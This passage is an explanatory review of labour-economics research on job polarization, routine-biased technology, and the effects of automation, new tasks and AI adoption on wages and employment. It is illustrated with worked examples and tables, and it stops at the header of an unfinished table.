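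Autor and colleagues also compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the dictionary to measure changes within occupations. Secretaries, for example, moved from typing and shorthand towards training staff and doing research. Occupations that adopted more computers lost routine cognitive tasks and gained nonroutine ones, but computer adoption was not linked to changes in routine manual tasks. Consoli, Marin and colleagues, in *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics*, attribute about a third of the decline in routine tasks between 1980 and 2010 to changes within occupations, which fixed task scores for each occupation do not capture.

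Autor and colleagues estimate that their model can explain 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. This figure is much less certain than the direction of the shift. When they count only movement between occupations, computerisation explains 20 to 25 percent of the shift. The calculation also treats computer adoption as the cause of task changes, although firms may decide on both at once. The task scores measure routine work only indirectly. Finger dexterity, for example, is used as a measure of routine work, but surgeons need it as much as assemblers do. When they used broader combinations of scores, the link between computers and routine cognitive tasks was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

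### Polarization in Europe

Routine jobs were traditionally in the middle of the skill distribution, according to the OECD. Many low-paid jobs, such as cleaning and personal care, are hard to reduce to rules. Replacing routine work should therefore remove jobs from the middle and leave those at both ends.

*Explaining job polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) found this pattern in 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. It grouped 21 occupations by average pay into four low-paid, nine middling and eight high-paid. In the article's figures, as reproduced by Autor, the middling occupations' share of employment fell in every country, by between 4.9 percentage points in Portugal and 14.9 in Ireland. In the 2011 version of the paper, which covers the period to 2006, the shares of office clerks, craft workers and machine operators fell, while those of managers, professionals,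 cleaners and personal service workers rose.

In that version, Goos and colleagues model an industry as a combination of tasks, with elasticity σ between them. Workers in one occupation do each task together with another input, which can be machines or workers abroad. If the other input becomes 1 percent cheaper, the demand for the occupation's labour changes by

(σ − ω) × m percent,

with the industry's output and costs held fixed. Here ω is the elasticity between workers and the other input within the task, and m is the other input's share of the task's cost. Firms replace workers inside the task, which reduces demand for them, but the task also becomes cheaper, so firms use more of it. Suppose that σ is 0.9 and machines account for 40 percent of the cost of clerical work. If ω is 2, a 10 percent fall in the cost of machines reduces the demand for clerks by about 4.4 percent. If ω is only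 0.5, it raises the demand by about 1.6 percent.

However, industry output also changes. Goos and colleagues borrow an example from Paul Krugman in which a hamburger needs one bun and one patty. If making a patty takes half as many workers, hamburgers become cheaper and people buy more of them. Bun-makers gain jobs although their work has not changed, and patty-makers lose fewer jobs than they would if sales stayed constant.

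Polarization can therefore occur within industries or through shifts in employment between them. Suppose that factories employ 60 percent of workers and hospitals 40 percent, and that half of factory jobs and a fifth of hospital jobs pay middling wages. Later, each employs half of all workers, and the share of middle-wage jobs has fallen to 40 percent in factories and 18 percent in hospitals. Middle-wage jobs have then fallen from 38 to 29 percent of total employment. If each change is weighted by the average of the starting and ending shares, changes within factories and hospitals account for 6.4 of the nine percentage points, and the movement of workers between them accounts for 2.6.

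The published model explains much of both parts of European polarization. The 2011 version attributes more of the polarization to routine-biased technology than to offshoring, and little to changes in wage-setting institutions. It finds that changes in product demand weakened polarization, as in the hamburger example.

The effects of technology are hard to separate from those of offshoring, because employers can often either automate routine work or send it abroad. Goos and colleagues report in their online appendix a correlation of 0.46 between how routine an occupation is and how easily it can be offshored. Their index of routineness is also based on scores from the US Dictionary of Occupational Titles, so it shows which jobs computers could put at risk but not when computers arrived.

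Evidence from the recession that began in 2008 partly fills that gap. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine Biased Technological Change in Western Europe?*, Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025) found that investment fell in the industries the recession hit hardest, while routine employment there rose relative to other industries. This is what one would expect if new equipment had been replacing routine workers.

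Losing routine jobs does not necessarily reduce total employment. Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2019), in *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, estimated that technology displaced many routine workers in the European Union between 1999 and 2010, but that higher demand for products created more jobs than it eliminated.

### Separating skills from tasks

In the two-skill model, a worker's education determines the work he or she does. Autor, Levy and Murnane relaxed this assumption by letting workers choose between routine and nonroutine tasks. A 2011 handbook chapter by Acemoglu and Autor, *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, went further, with three skill levels and a continuous range of tasks. In Autor's description, workers of different skill levels compete with one another and with machines for each task, and who or what performs it depends on comparative advantage.

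Suppose a firm ranks its tasks from the simplest to the most complex. Low-skilled workers do the simplest tasks, medium-skilled workers the middle ones and high-skilled workers the most complex. Software takes over some of the middle tasks. The medium-skilled workers have to compete for tasks at the edges of their old range, so their pay falls relative to both other groups. If they are almost as good as low-skilled workers at the simplest tasks but much worse than high-skilled workers at the most complex ones, most of them move to simpler tasks. More people can then work in low-paid jobs even though no invention has changed those jobs. The model of Goos and colleagues leaves out this movement because it ties each occupation to its own task.

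### When the two accounts agree

Acemoglu and Restrepo include both accounts in a single equation by adding a term to the two-skill equation. The new term measures the effect of changes in task shares, the weight in production of the tasks assigned to each group. If a new technology makes workers more efficient without directly reassigning any tasks, this term is zero and the two models make the same prediction for the premium.

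Firms may still reassign some tasks because wages have changed, but ε already includes that response, so it can be larger than σ. An estimate of 1.41 for college and high-school workers is therefore compatible with tasks being complements.

Even when machines take over tasks, the college premium alone may not be enough to tell the two accounts apart. If automation removes 10 percent of the tasks that less educated workers do, weighted by productivity, the premium rises by 10 / 1.41, or about 7 percent. A rise of about 24 percent in the relative efficiency of graduates would have the same effect. But automation can raise the premium with a much smaller gain in TFP than a rise in graduates' efficiency would bring, and it can lower less educated workers' real wages.

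These objections leave much of the skill-biased account intact. Katz and Murphy's equation includes a shift in relative demand, D, but that shift need not come from graduates becoming more efficient, so the problem of technological regress applies to one interpretation of D rather than to the equation. Two groups may well be enough for a study of the college premium. Autor, Levy and Murnane used a two-group model to calculate the rise in demand for graduates that their task measures were meant to explain. For the United States between 1970 and 1998, routine bias is largely a proposed cause of skill bias.

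The two accounts conflict when machines take over skilled work. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of the Industrial Revolution, when machines automated the spinning, weaving and knitting done by skilled artisans. Such automation can lower the skill premium in a task-based model, but not in a model where technology always favours skilled workers.

### Polarization before computers

If computers caused polarization, it should have begun when firms adopted them. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) studied a much longer period by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. A large language model wrote the descriptions for every decade from 1850 to 2010. An occupation counts as exposed if its tasks closely resemble the inventions patented at the time.

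After 1980, occupations in the middle of the pay distribution were more exposed than those at either end, as the routine account predicts. But Schmidt and colleagues conclude that technology was probably already polarizing employment by the mid-twentieth century, and they find some evidence of this between 1910 and 1960. The pattern became stronger after 1980, and technology explained more of it. Their evidence for the early decades depends on how accurately a modern language model describes the work of that time.

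The earlier polarization probably had a different cause. Inventions before 1980 mainly resembled manual tasks and became more related to cognitive tasks only later. Occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed to inventions tended to gain employment before information technology spread, but to lose it after the 1960s. Computers following programmed rules can therefore explain the later period better than the earlier one, when machines mostly replaced physical work.

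The same data also support the skill-biased account. In every period that Schmidt and colleagues studied, technology shifted employment away from occupations with less educated workers. That pattern lasted longer and was more consistent than the hollowing-out of the middle.

The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, also dates the decline of middle-wage occupations to at least 1950, but calls it "occupational upgrading". Growth was mostly in higher-wage occupations, while low-wage occupations stayed below 15 percent of employment and grew in importance only in the 2000s. The institute argues that a decline this old cannot explain why wage trends changed later, and concludes that no existing technology-based account adequately explains them.

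## Better tools, automation and new tasks have different effects

In the two-skill model, a new technology can only make a group of workers more or less efficient. Acemoglu and colleagues use their task model to compare that change with automation, in which machines take over tasks people used to do, and with the creation of new tasks for people. These three changes can have very different effects on pay, even when they add the same amount to productivity.

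### How the model determines wages

Suppose a company employs technicians at $24 an hour and engineers at $60. In an hour, a technician can complete 12 equipment tests, 6 repair plans or 4 designs, while an engineer can complete 15 tests, 16 repair plans or 15 designs. The engineers are faster at everything, but a test costs $2 from a technician and $4 from an engineer, while a design costs $6 from a technician and $4 from an engineer. The company therefore gives the designs to the engineers and the tests to the technicians, who have a comparative advantage in tests because the engineers' speed advantage is smallest there. Repair plans also go to the engineers, but at $3.75 from an engineer and $4 from a technician, they are what economists call a marginal task, one that a small change in wages would move to the other group.

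Once firms have assigned every task to the cheapest worker or machine, the total hours they want from a group of workers g must equal the hours that the group supplies, L_g:

Y × A_g^(σ−1) × Γ_g × w_g^(−σ) = L_g.

Y is total output, A_g is the group's efficiency across all tasks, and w_g is its real wage. Γ_g is the group's task share, which is proportional to the number of its tasks if the group is equally productive at all of them. Solving for the wage gives

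w_g = (Y / L_g)^(1/σ) × A_g^((σ−1)/σ) × Γ_g^(1/σ).

A group earns more when the economy produces more, when the group itself is smaller, and when it has more tasks to spread its hours over. Acemoglu and colleagues set σ at 0.5 in their calculations, so 1/σ is 2, and a group that loses 1 percent of its task share loses about 2 percent of its wage, before counting any rise in total output. Greater efficiency also lowers the wage at a given level of output when tasks are complements, as in the laundry example.

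### Technology when groups do not compete

In the simplest version of the model, each group of workers can do only its own tasks and machines can do only theirs. Firms therefore cannot reassign tasks when wages change, so a task share changes only if technology changes it directly. The formulas below are approximations for small changes, and y is the percentage growth in total output caused by the technology.

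| Technological change | Percentage change in the group's real wage |
|---|---|
| The group becomes a percent more efficient at its tasks | (1/σ) × [y − (1−σ) × a] |
| Machines improve at tasks they already do | (1/σ) × y |
| Machines take over d percent of the group's tasks | (1/σ) × (y − d) |
| New tasks add n percent to the group's task share | (1/σ) × (y − m + n) |

Every formula contains the productivity effect, (1/σ) × y. The formulas differ in what they add to it or take away.

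When a group becomes more efficient, the extra term is a task-price effect, in which the group produces more but the price of what it produces falls. Whether the group improves at some of its tasks or at everything doesn't matter here. A lighter hammer helps carpenters only when they are hammering, while better eyesight would help them at any task. But if carpenters cannot take over other groups' tasks, only the average improvement in the work they already do affects their pay.

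When machines get better at tasks they already do, every group's wage rises by the same percentage. An example is a more powerful inventory system that replaces an older one. No worker loses a task to it. If tasks are complements, labour's share of total income also rises, because the machine tasks become cheaper and firms spend a smaller part of their budget on them.

Automation is different because a machine that previously could not do a task becomes able to do it for less than the worker costs. The group's wage then reflects the displacement effect, −d/σ, as well as the productivity effect. Average wages still rise, by

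(the group's share of all wages) × d × π,

where π is close to the percentage by which the machine undercuts the worker. This result depends on competitive markets, constant returns to scale and a ready supply of machines at constant cost. Automation always reduces labour's share of income in the model, even when it raises average wages. Moving a task to workers abroad has the same effects as giving it to a machine, so long as trade is balanced.

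New tasks raise the task share of the group that gets them, the opposite of automation's effect. Acemoglu and colleagues give radiology, programming and management consulting as examples of work that technology made possible. Workers who get new tasks can spread their hours over more activities, without the fall in prices that comes from doing more of the same thing. The term m, the growth in the total number of tasks, appears because each old task becomes a smaller part of production. New tasks also raise labour's share of income.

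### Why a small cost saving can cause a large wage gap

The table below applies the formulas to a group that earns a tenth of all wages, with σ at 0.5 and machines receiving 40 percent of total income. Each change is just large enough to raise average wages by 0.05 percent.

| Change | Size of the change | Wage of the affected group | Wage of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group becomes more efficient | 0.5% | −0.40% | +0.10% |
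| Machines improve at their own tasks | 0.075% | +0.05% | +0.05% |
| Automation that saves 40% | 1.25% of the group's tasks | −2.20% | +0.30% |
| Automation that saves 5% | 10% of the group's tasks | −17.95% | +2.05% |
| New tasks with a surplus of 40% | 1.25% more tasks | +2.30% | −0.20% |

Greater efficiency creates a gap of half a percentage point between the group and everyone else. Automation creates a gap of 2.5 points if the machines save 40 percent, and 20 points if they save 5 percent.

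The size of the gap depends on the ratio of the change's effect on demand for the group to its effect on productivity. For a gain in workers' efficiency, this ratio is −(1−σ), which cannot go below −1 and equals −0.5 in the example. For automation it is −1/π, where π is the cost saving. The ratio is −2.5 when the saving is 40 percent and −20 when it is 5 percent, and its magnitude grows without limit as the saving approaches zero. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker still replaces the worker in the whole task, so demand for the worker falls as much as if the machine were far cheaper, but productivity rises very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

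Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that automation could account for the rise in the American college premium between 1963 and 1987 while adding only 0.54 percent a year to total factor productivity, assuming it cut costs by 30 percent. Explaining the same rise by gains in graduates' efficiency would require those gains to add at least 1.9 percent a year.

A large saving does not necessarily protect the displaced group, however. At σ = 0.5, π never exceeds 2, even if the machine costs almost nothing. If a group earning a tenth of all wages lost 10 percent of its tasks, its pay would then still fall by about 16 percent, because most of the productivity gain would go to other people. In this simplest case, the size of the saving mainly determines how much everyone else gains. It matters more for the displaced workers if they can move into other tasks.

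In the new-task row, workers who get none of the new tasks lose slightly, because buyers spend part of their budget on the new tasks and less on the old ones. In practice, though, Acemoglu and colleagues expect new tasks to raise pay across all groups, partly because workers who receive them become more expensive and leave some of their old tasks to others.

### How a shock to one group reaches others

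Suppose a machine takes over some of the technicians' equipment tests and their wage falls by 8 percent, from $24 to $22.08. A repair plan from a technician now costs $3.68, less than the engineers' $3.75, so the company gives repair plans to the technicians. The technicians recover some of the demand they lost, but the engineers now have fewer tasks, and there is downward pressure on their pay too. The engineers may then compete harder for managers' tasks.

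Acemoglu and colleagues call these "ripple effects" and add up all the rounds of reassignment in a propagation matrix, a table with a row and a column for every group. Each entry shows how a change in demand for one group affects another group's wage. Competition for marginal tasks spreads a loss over more people but hardly changes the total gain from the technology.

In the simplest example, two groups of workers each earn half of all wages, and one loses 10 percent of its tasks to machines. The wage gap that opens between them is 10 percent divided by the overall elasticity of substitution between the groups. This elasticity equals σ if the groups do not compete for tasks and is higher if they do.

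| Elasticity between the groups | Wages if automation saves 5% (displaced group / other group) | Wages if automation saves 40% (displaced group / other group) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no competition) | −9.75% / +10.25% | −8.0% / +12.0% |
| 2 | −2.25% / +2.75% | −0.5% / +4.5% |
| 4 | −1.0% / +1.5% | +0.75% / +3.25% |

The displaced workers gain only if they can easily take over other tasks and the machines cut costs a lot. More generally, Acemoglu and colleagues find that automation lowers a group's real wage when that group loses most of the tasks being automated, when its workers can't easily take over other groups' tasks, and when the cost saving is small.

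Automation can also lower the wages of workers whose own tasks have not been automated. If two groups have nearly the same abilities, displaced members of one compete directly with the other, and both groups' wages fall. Automating the tasks of middle-paid workers can therefore reduce the pay of the lowest-paid workers.

Competition also makes improving at some tasks different from improving at all of them. Suppose the elasticity between the two groups is 2 and one group becomes 10 percent more efficient. If it improves only at the tasks it already does, its wage falls by 2.5 percent relative to the other group's. If it improves at every task, including those the other group does, its relative wage rises by 5 percent because it can take over some of the other group's work. Economists usually model skill-biased technology as the second case. The effect of such technology on relative wages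 depends entirely on the elasticity between groups and disappears if that elasticity is 1, whereas automation changes relative wages at any elasticity.

### Wages and hours in 500 groups of American workers

To test these predictions, Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They compared changes in each group's hourly wages and hours worked between 1980 and 2016 with the tasks the group had lost to automation and the new tasks it had gained.

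Nobody records how many tasks a group loses, so they estimated it. They began with the fall in labour's share of income in each industry and kept only the part they could predict from the industry's use of robots, specialised machinery and specialised software. They then assumed that automation displaces only workers in routine jobs, all at the same rate. A group's estimated loss therefore depends on how much of its pay came from each industry in 1980 and how concentrated it was in routine jobs there.

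Suppose automation reduced labour's share of income by 20 percent in one industry and had no effect elsewhere. A group of workers that earned half its pay in that industry and was 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as the industry's whole workforce would have lost 15 percent of its tasks (0.5 × 1.5 × 20).

To measure new tasks, Acemoglu and colleagues counted new job titles in the 1977 and 1991 editions of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and in the 2000 census. They measured each group's exposure to new tasks by the share of its pay that came from occupations with new titles. A new title could be a new name for old work, but total pay grew faster in occupations with more new titles.

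By these measures, workers lost an average of 19 percent of their tasks to automation and gained 22 percent from new tasks. Workers without a college degree mostly lost between 20 and 30 percent. Graduates lost few tasks to automation and gained more new tasks than workers without a degree.

Groups that lost an additional 10 percent of their tasks to automation had about 12 percent lower wages in 2016, relative to other groups, and worked 8.2 percent fewer hours per person. Groups that gained an additional 10 percent in new tasks had 8.5 percent higher relative wages and worked 26 percent more hours.

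When Acemoglu and colleagues control for education, gender and developments in particular industries, the wage results change little, but the hours results change more. An additional 10 percent in new tasks is then associated with only 6 to 9 percent more hours, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The 26 percent figure therefore probably reflects other advantages of educated groups as well as their new tasks. The link between automation and hours, by contrast, roughly doubles with these controls.

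The two task measures alone account for 67 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups. With the controls, the equation accounts for 84 percent, but the controls contribute only 4 to 6 points of that. They include education, which should pick up any technology that made graduates more efficient at everything. Their small contribution is evidence against the simplest skill-biased account, although education is only a rough proxy for such technology. Acemoglu and colleagues also find similar effects within the groups with and without a degree, so the result does not come only from comparing graduates with everyone else.

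### From relative wages to actual gains and losses

Comparing groups cannot show whether automation made any of them worse off in absolute terms, because a productivity gain that reaches everyone does not change the differences between them. Such comparisons also leave out competition between groups. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used the model to calculate the full effects. They assumed that automation cut the cost of a task by 30 percent in every industry, a figure that comes from industrial robots in manufacturing. They had no direct estimate of the surplus from new tasks and assumed that it was also 30 percent.

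By one estimate, a group bears about 45 percent of a fall in demand for its work, and the rest spreads to other groups through competition. The elasticity of substitution is about 2 between workers with a college degree and those with a postgraduate degree, but 0.95 between college graduates and people who did not finish high school.

In these calculations, automation between 1980 and 2016 lowered real wages by 4.3 percent for high-school graduates and by 8.1 percent for people who did not finish high school. Without competition between groups, the losses would have been 10.1 and 16.2 percent. Automation raised wages by 17.6 percent for college graduates and by 22.9 percent for people with postgraduate degrees.

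| Cause | Share of differences in wage growth explained | Effect on average wages, 1980–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 55.3% | +4.4% |
| New tasks | 8.7% | +7.1% |
| Productivity growth within industries | 7.5% | +15.4% |
| Changes in firms' markups | 0.7% | −3.9% |

Automation accounts for most of the inequality but little of the growth in average wages. Productivity growth that was neutral within each industry accounts for most of that wage growth and little of the inequality. New tasks raised wages for everyone but somewhat increased inequality between groups, because educated workers received more of them.

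New tasks have not always favoured graduates. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that, across 44 American industries, the relative demand for college workers grew less between 1947 and 1987 in industries with more new tasks, but grew more in such industries after 1987. Their explanation is that less educated workers had a comparative advantage in many of the earlier new tasks.

Acemoglu and colleagues have no direct measure of technologies that make workers more efficient, so they calculate how much inequality such technologies could cause. If automation of tasks done by people who did not finish high school raised TFP by 1 percent, their wages would fall by about 22 percent and college graduates' wages would rise by about 8 percent. If better tools for those workers' existing tasks produced the same TFP gain, their wages would fall by 2.1 percent and graduates' wages would rise by 2.6 percent.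 If greater efficiency at every task produced the gain, both groups' wages would rise by about 2 percent.

The calculated effects on wage levels are less reliable than those on relative wages. Together, the four causes predict that average real wages would grow by 23 percent, but they grew by only about 5 percent after adjusting for changes in the workforce. The results also depend on the cost saving of 30 percent, since a lower figure would mean a smaller productivity gain and larger real losses for less educated workers.

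### Two puzzles

Acemoglu and colleagues point out two results that their model cannot explain, one of which they call the "missing technology puzzle". Because the supply of graduates kept growing after 1980, demand must have shifted towards them by much more than the change in wages shows, as it had in Katz and Murphy's data.

Automation can be the largest known cause of the change in relative wages even though most of the shift in demand has some other cause. Suppose graduates' relative pay rose by 20 points, although the growth in their numbers alone would have reduced it by 56. Demand must then have raised it by 76. A technology that contributed 11 points would account for 55 percent of the rise in pay but only about 14 percent of the shift in demand. The actual estimates are similar. Automation explains about 14.5 percent of the shifts in demand between groups, new tasks explain 2.1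 percent, and about 82 percent remains unexplained.

The "incidence puzzle" is that wages and hours responded more strongly to changes in demand than they should have. When demand for a group falls by 1 percent, its wage should fall by at most 1/(σ + e) percent and its hours by at most e/(σ + e) percent, where e is the percentage by which people reduce their hours when their wage falls by 1 percent. If σ and e are both 0.5, the limits are 1 percent for wages and 0.5 percent for hours. The estimated falls are around 1.25 percent for wages and 1.4 percent for hours. A lower σ or e could explain the fall in wages, but no value of either would allow hours to fall by more than 1 percent.

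Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that both puzzles arise because the model assumes perfectly competitive labour markets. But some workers earn more than people with the same skills earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union or a firm's pay policy. Economists call this extra pay a rent.

Suppose a call centre pays its agents $30 an hour, although they could earn only $20 in other jobs, and software can do an hour of their work for $25. The firm saves $5 for each hour it automates. But the software uses $25 of resources to free an hour of labour that will produce $20 elsewhere, so the economy loses $5. If the firm had paid its agents $20 an hour, it would have kept them.

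Acemoglu and Restrepo measure the effects of this behaviour in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2026), using American data for the same period. They find that automation explains 52 percent of the rise in inequality between groups, and that the loss of rents accounts for about a fifth of that effect. They estimate that replacing workers because of their premiums offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation, which would help explain why extensive automation produced little growth.

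Rents could also explain part of the incidence puzzle. A worker who loses a well-paid job to a machine loses the premium as well as the task, so wages fall by more than they would in a competitive market. According to *Study*, an article from MIT's school of humanities and social sciences, the largest effects within exposed groups were between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay, where one would expect to find workers with premiums. However, the decline of unions could also have removed premiums from the better-paid workers in these groups, so the pattern does not by itself prove that automation was responsible.

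### Is it automation that the study measures?

Critics have proposed other causes of the same wage trends. ITIF (2021), an American think tank that opposes taxes on robots, notes that wages began to diverge by education around 1981 and points to weaker unions, low-skilled immigration and the minimum wage. In principle, these could also affect the study's measure of automation. If a weaker union reduced labour's share of income in an industry that was also buying robots, the study would attribute the whole fall to the robots.

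Acemoglu and colleagues reply with checks from an earlier version of the study. The results on automation were similar when it controlled for union coverage, the minimum wage, offshoring and imports from China. They were also similar when it used robots, machinery and software directly instead of converting them into a fall in labour's share, and when it allowed separate trends for the measure's two ingredients, routine jobs and industries where labour's share was falling. These checks make it unlikely that unions or the minimum wage explain the whole pattern, but they cannot fully separate causes that affect each other. In an MIT News article, Acemoglu acknowledged that the study does not completely rule out nontechnological explanations, and that institutional factors such as workers' bargaining power often influence the pace of automation.

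The timing of the effects is also disputed. Mishel (2022), in *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression*, argues that automation was always a weak explanation for wage trends after 1979 and that there has been no basis for considering it a significant cause since the mid-1990s. The study's headline estimates cannot settle this, because they compare 1980 with 2016 and do not show when the changes took place. However, the earlier version of the study found similar results for shorter periods within that span, which counts against Mishel's claim.

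Part of this disagreement concerns a different theory. EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* argues against the belief that American workers lack the skills to deal with new technology. In the task model, workers who have every skill they previously needed can still lose pay just because a machine has become slightly cheaper at their tasks.

Studies that observe automation more directly give the model some independent support. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on firms in Denmark, France and the Netherlands that links robot adoption to a lower share of income for labour and fewer routine jobs. In the Dutch data, the workers who lost out were in routine blue-collar jobs, as the model predicts. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2024) reviews the wider literature and finds "wide qualitative support" for the displacement effect. Restrepo helped to develop the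 model, but this is a modest conclusion about the direction of the effect. It does not confirm that automation caused half of the rise in inequality.

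## How workers and firms redistribute effort within and between jobs

When machines take over some of an occupation's tasks, employers do not necessarily need fewer workers, because workers can spend the time saved on other tasks and a firm whose costs have fallen can sell more. For example, an accountant whose software files expense claims may do more auditing, and the firm may win more clients.

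*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) separates these effects in a model and estimates them for American companies that adopted AI, mostly before generative AI became common.

### Machines, tasks, occupations and products

The model has four layers. Machines (including software) and labour together complete a task. Tasks make up the output of an occupation, occupations make up a firm's product, and customers choose between the products of different firms. Each layer has its own elasticity of substitution:

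- ω, between machines and labour within a task
- σ, between tasks within a job
- χ, between occupations within a firm
- ρ, between the products of different firms

If machines account for 40 percent of the cost of a task and become 10 percent cheaper, the task costs about 4 percent less. If ω is 3, firms then use about 12 percent (3 × 4) less labour for each unit of the task. As in the model of Goos and colleagues, the lower cost also raises demand for the task. Here, the size of that increase depends on how much of the firm's work has become cheaper. The table below holds wages constant and sets σ at 0.5 and χ at 2. These values and that of ω come from an illustration by Hampole and colleagues.

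| What becomes 4% cheaper | Rise in demand for the task | Change in labour used |
|---|---|---|
| One small task within a job | σ × 4 = 2% | −10% |
| Every task in one small occupation | χ × 4 = 8% | −4% |
| Every task in the firm, if ρ is 2 | ρ × 4 = 8% | −4% |
| Every task in the firm, if ρ is 4 | ρ × 4 = 16% | +4% |

The model assumes that ω is greater than σ, so labour in the task falls. Labour in the occupation falls if ω is greater than χ. If all of a firm's occupations are equally exposed, the firm's total employment rises only if ρ is greater than ω, meaning that customers respond to the lower price more strongly than the firm replaces labour with machines.

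If AI affects only some occupations, the others gain under the weaker condition that ρ is greater than χ. The firm uses relatively more of the work that has become cheaper, but it also sells more of its product. In the hamburger example, buns and patties come in fixed proportions, so χ is zero and any rise in sales creates work for the bun-makers.

The value of ρ depends on how many competitors adopt the same technology. Customers can switch between two banks more easily than they can replace banking with something else. A bank that adopts AI before its rivals may therefore hire more people while the rivals shrink. If every bank adopts it, none gains a price advantage, and employment depends on how much demand for banking rises at the lower price. AI can also increase a firm's employment by helping it introduce new products.

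### Average exposure and concentration

A new technology rarely affects all the tasks in a job equally. Let g_j be the proportional fall in the cost of machines for task j, and v_j the importance of that task, with the weights v_j summing to 1. Hampole and colleagues show that two numbers approximately summarise the direct effect on the job:

average exposure: M = Σ v_j × g_j

concentration: V = Σ v_j × (g_j − M)².

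Concentration is the variance of exposure across the job's tasks. It is zero if every task is equally exposed and high if a few tasks account for most of the exposure. The change in employment in the job is then approximately

−a × M + b × V + the effect of the firm's growth.

The coefficient a is

λ × k × (ω − χ) / (λ + ω × k + χ × (1 − k)),

where k is the machines' share of costs and λ is the percentage rise in the number of people who take the job when its pay rises by 1 percent. Average exposure therefore reduces employment if ω is greater than χ, as in the table. With the values used there and λ at 1, a 10 percent fall in machine costs across the whole job reduces employment by about 1.2 percent. This is less than the 4 percent in the table because pay also falls, which makes it worthwhile for the firm to keep more workers.

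When machines become much cheaper in one task, the firm needs less labour for it. If the firm's other tasks complement that one, it also wants more of them done, so an hour spent on them becomes more valuable. Workers can shift their time to those tasks and produce more than they could if the technology had affected everything they do.

Suppose two jobs each consist of checking documents and advising clients, with half the working time on each. In the first job, the cost of machines halves for both tasks. In the second, it halves twice for checking documents and does not change for advising clients. Average exposure is one halving per task in both jobs. The table shows exact solutions of the model for this case and for one with twice the exposure, with the firm's overall costs held fixed.

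| | Machine cost after the change (checking / advising) | Time spent checking | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One halving per task, spread evenly | 50% / 50% | 50% | −10% |
| One halving per task, concentrated | 25% / 100% | 19% | −2.5% |
| Two halvings per task, spread evenly | 25% / 25% | 50% | −22% |
| Two halvings per task, concentrated | 6% / 100% | 4% | +6% |

With the larger improvement, employment falls by more than a fifth in the evenly exposed job but rises in the other job, where workers have almost stopped checking documents. Their advice is worth more because the checking that goes with it has become so cheap.

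Some of this protection would remain even if workers had to keep spending half their time on each task, because more efficient checking would still make advice more valuable. The smaller concentrated improvement would then reduce employment by about 5 percent, compared with 2.5 percent and 10 percent in the other two cases.

### Finding AI in résumés and job postings

To test the model, Hampole and colleagues used about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job postings linked to publicly traded American companies. The postings cover 2010 to 2023, and the employment analysis covers 2014 to 2023. The researchers looked for employees who had built or adapted AI systems for their firms, and used a language model to extract more than a million AI applications from the job descriptions on their résumés.

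They then compared the wording of each application with about 20,000 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They counted a task as exposed to an application if the pair was among the closest 5 percent. One JPMorgan employee, for example, had worked on forecasting risk and fraud in lending. The closest match was a credit analyst's task, preparing reports on the risk of lending money. A task's exposure therefore differs between firms, even within the same occupation.

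This method misses AI that firms buy from outside. Even so, the share of firms with at least one AI worker correlates strongly with the adoption rates in a Census Bureau survey, at about 0.9 across groups of firms defined by sector and size.

The researchers checked whether firms later asked for different skills, because similar wording cannot show whether AI replaces people in a task or helps them with it. They compared tasks within the same occupation, firm and year, and allowed for national trends in each task. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much exposure typically differs from its average), relative demand for the related skills fell by about 2 percent over five years. In postings for insurance claims adjusters, for instance, skills related to reviewing documents and investigating claims became much less common.

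The result suggests that employers shifted work away from exposed tasks, although the skills listed in job advertisements are only a rough guide to how people spend their time. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Hampole and colleagues estimated it at 4.5 percent in the first version of the paper, from February 2025.

### Comparing firms with different hiring networks

Firms choose whether to use AI and what to use it for. If growing firms are more likely to adopt it, or if firms automate jobs they find hard to fill, a simple comparison confuses the effects of AI with the reasons for adopting it. Hampole and colleagues therefore predicted each firm's AI use from the universities its employees had attended in 2005–2009 and from how many graduates of those universities later worked on AI at other firms.

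The researchers give the example of two similar financial companies, BNY Mellon and State Street. BNY Mellon has traditionally hired from universities in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, while State Street has hired mainly from universities in Massachusetts. If the Massachusetts universities start to produce more AI specialists, State Street can adopt AI more easily, for reasons that have little to do with its own prospects. To predict which jobs a firm's AI would affect, the researchers used how exposed the same occupations were to AI at other firms.

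This method assumes that a firm's old hiring links affect its later growth only through AI. That might be wrong if, for example, firms that recruit from leading universities are better managed. The results became only slightly weaker when the researchers excluded the 50 universities with the most graduates in AI jobs, the 50 firms with the most AI workers, and high-tech industries.

A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of employment within the firm by about 14.5 percent over five years, while the same increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 percent. The two measures have a correlation of about 0.67, so their effects often partly cancel. An occupation one standard deviation higher on both would lose about 7 percent of its employment share.

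The effect of concentration is the less certain of the two. Without the university-based predictions, the estimates are a fall of about 8 percent and a rise of only about 2 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to measurement error, which is plausible because many firms have only a few AI applications for calculating a variance. The first version of their paper predicted AI use from the movement of workers between firms instead, and produced estimates of 14 and 8 percent, similar to those based on universities.

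A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's AI use raised its revenue growth over five years by 9.7 percentage points and its employment growth by 6.8 points. Some of this growth may have come at the expense of competitors, so employment might not rise by the same amount if every firm adopted AI.

### Why the net effects were small

The table below shows estimated effects on employment, in percent, over five years for five groups of occupations. All figures are relative to the average across occupations, so a positive number in the second column means a group was less exposed than average.

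| Occupation group | Average exposure | Concentration | Employers' AI use | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
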